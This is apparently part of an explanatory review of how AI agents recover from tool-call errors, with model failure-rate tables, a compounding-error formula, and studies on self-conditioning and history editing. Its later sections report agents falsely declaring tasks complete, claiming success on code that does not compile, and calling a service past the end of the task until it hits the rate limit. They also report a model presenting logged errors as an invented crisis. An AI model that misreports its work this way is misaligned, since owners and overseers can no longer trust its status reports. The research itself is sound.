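| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
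| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.1% | 18.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.1% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

These figures are much less alarming than the results of tests with injected failures, but they measure something different. Bandi and colleagues don't report how many errors the agents met, so a low figure may mean that a model recovers well or that it rarely met errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call at all in a quarter of its failures, so those runs contained no tool-calling errors to recover from.

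Claude Opus 4.6 failed to recover from errors in about 1% of its tasks, and the newer Opus 4.7 in 2.5%. This increase is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 recovers less well, because it probably kept going for longer and met more errors. Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures, compared with 3.8% for Opus 4.7.

Silent failures are also hard to see in these results. If an agent accepts a wrong value from a server, the diagnosis may be faulty synthesis or an invented fact, both of which count as reasoning errors.

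### What recovery is worth

A simple model shows how recovery affects a long task. Suppose a task needs *n* calls, each call goes wrong with probability *p*, and the agent repairs each error with probability *r*. If the calls are independent and any unrepaired error ruins the task, the chance of success is

(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 5%, this gives:

| Errors repaired | Success on a task of 40 calls | Calls at which success falls to 50% |
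|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 14 |
| Half | 36% | 27 |
| 90% | 82% | 138 |

Only the rate of unrepaired errors, *p*(1 − *r*), matters, so repairing half of all errors has the same effect as making half as many. As *r* approaches 1, each further increase of the same size removes a larger share of the remaining errors. Raising *r* from 80% to 90% halves them, as does raising it from 0% to 50%.

The formula doesn't account for needless corrections. If the agent also spoils a correct call with probability *q*, the chance that a call ends up right is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *pr*. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct calls succeeds in 56% of 40-call tasks, compared with 82% if it spoiled none.

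Real tasks can succeed even when an agent leaves some errors unrepaired. In Kraishan's tests, agents overlooked many corrupted values and still left the system in the expected state.

### Whether one error leads to more

The calls in a run are not independent. Some of this dependence makes completion rates on long tasks higher than the formula predicts, because errors concentrate in hard tasks. If half of all tasks had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 10% per call, the average rate would still be 5%, but without repairs agents would complete 51% of 40-call tasks instead of 13%.

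Dependence within a run can work the other way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as they received one word per turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of remaining error-free fall below 50% within 15 turns.

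To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The model was less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors alone don't explain the decline. Larger models were more accurate after a long but correct history, but models with more than 200 billion parameters still did worse after a history of errors.

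Qwen3 models with reasoning on did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because training rewarded correct results and because earlier reasoning was removed from the conversation. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their previous answers. An agent often can't ignore its history like this, because it has to know what it has already changed. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on agent benchmarks that are more realistic than the running-total task.

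In the formula, self-conditioning makes no difference if the agent never repairs its errors, because the first error already fails the task. It matters when a repaired error stays in the conversation. For the agent that repairs 90% of its errors, success on 40 calls falls from 82% to 74% if its error rate doubles from 5% to 10% after the first mistake, and to 55% if the rate rises to 25%.

There is some evidence that coding agents make many more errors when a failed attempt is still in the context. Gumaan cites the Context-Contaminated Restart Model (2026), which uses data from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, to estimate that the error rate is 7.1 times as high in this case. Treating the attempts as independent would overestimate the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points. Part of the increase in errors may come from task difficulty, because agents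 need a second attempt mainly on hard tasks.

### Cleaning up the history

If old errors cause new ones, a developer might remove the old ones from the conversation. This helped the models without reasoning that Sinha and colleagues tested, but in their task a mistake existed only in the text. A mistaken tool call may also have changed an outside system, and editing the conversation does not undo that change.

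In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which agents fill the slots of a plan, such as a meal for each day. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value on its own, froze each one, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there with each of four versions of the history. The wrong value remained in the plan in all four. They scored the models by the share of the next few unfinished or wrong slots they got right.

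| History | Slots right |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Wrong call rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Original, with a note that contains no information | 51% |
| Original, with a note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |

The models did worse when the history was rewritten to contain the right value than when the mistake was left in place. The most likely reason is that the rewritten history makes the slot look finished, so the model has no reason to return to it. Pakhomov and colleagues leave this open, because the two ways of giving the right value differ in other respects. For example, the note came in a user message, while the rewritten call was the agent's own. Most continuations also used up their limit of 24 steps, which may have affected the scores.

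A second experiment, on simulated everyday apps, changed the tool's response to a database write. When the write had not taken effect, task success was 45% with a failure message and 28% with a false success message. When the write had taken effect, a true success message raised task success from 38% to 49%. A developer who shortens or tidies an agent's history should therefore keep any error whose effects the agent hasn't yet undone.

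### Silent failures in one production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. In each incident, something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem.

The clearest case of a misread error developed in four steps:

1. A nightly job sent notes to a language model to extract themes. A malformed character broke one request, and the server answered "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
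2. A logging function wrote this message to the channel that carried the model's answers, so the script stored it as an answer.
3. A second model, whose task was to connect the themes, found the error messages among them and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
4. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

No such crisis existed. The failure was explicit when it occurred, but the second model received it as ordinary content. Sethi and colleagues' model was never dishonest after a plain server error, so the second model might have reported this failure if the software had passed it on as an error. The most important fix was a single operator that sent log messages to a separate channel.

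In another incident, every call succeeded, but the owner got no answer to any message for 13 hours. The agent had dealt with an alert and written "task complete" in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. It treated the file as a notepad, but the software reserves it for a status check. When the file has any content, the software tells the model to reply with a bare acknowledgement, then deletes that reply before it is sent. The agent had little chance of recovering, because the call that wrote to the file had succeeded and only its side effect was wrong.

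The longest failure was a backup that didn't run for 60 days. It lasted that long partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output. The people and software investigating took this to mean that nothing was wrong. Similarly, an agent that gets an empty list from a search can't tell whether there were no results or it had no access, unless the tool returns different output for each.

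A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, largely because Wu included only silent failures, which rules out any that a test caught immediately. The study has more serious limits. It covers one system with an unusually attentive owner, and it leaves out failures that are still unnoticed. Wu worked out the causes afterwards with Claude, which had helped build the system and drafted the paper, and there was no independent check. Wu also doesn't report how many calls the system made, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the 22 incidents.

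Developers surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described agents that report success although the code doesn't compile, and agents that keep calling a service after solving the task until they hit its rate limit. These accounts confirm that such failures happen outside benchmarks, but they don't show how often either.

In 1,074 of Pakhomov and colleagues' 1,350 original runs on the planning benchmark, agents declared the task finished. In 393 of those (37%), the plan still contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed. The tool had made the change the agent requested, but the request was wrong. In their runs on the simulated apps, all 72 writes that the tools reported as successful did take effect. The false completions on the planning benchmark arose without anyone planting an error, but its difficulty is adjustable, so the 37% isn't an estimate for deployed agents.
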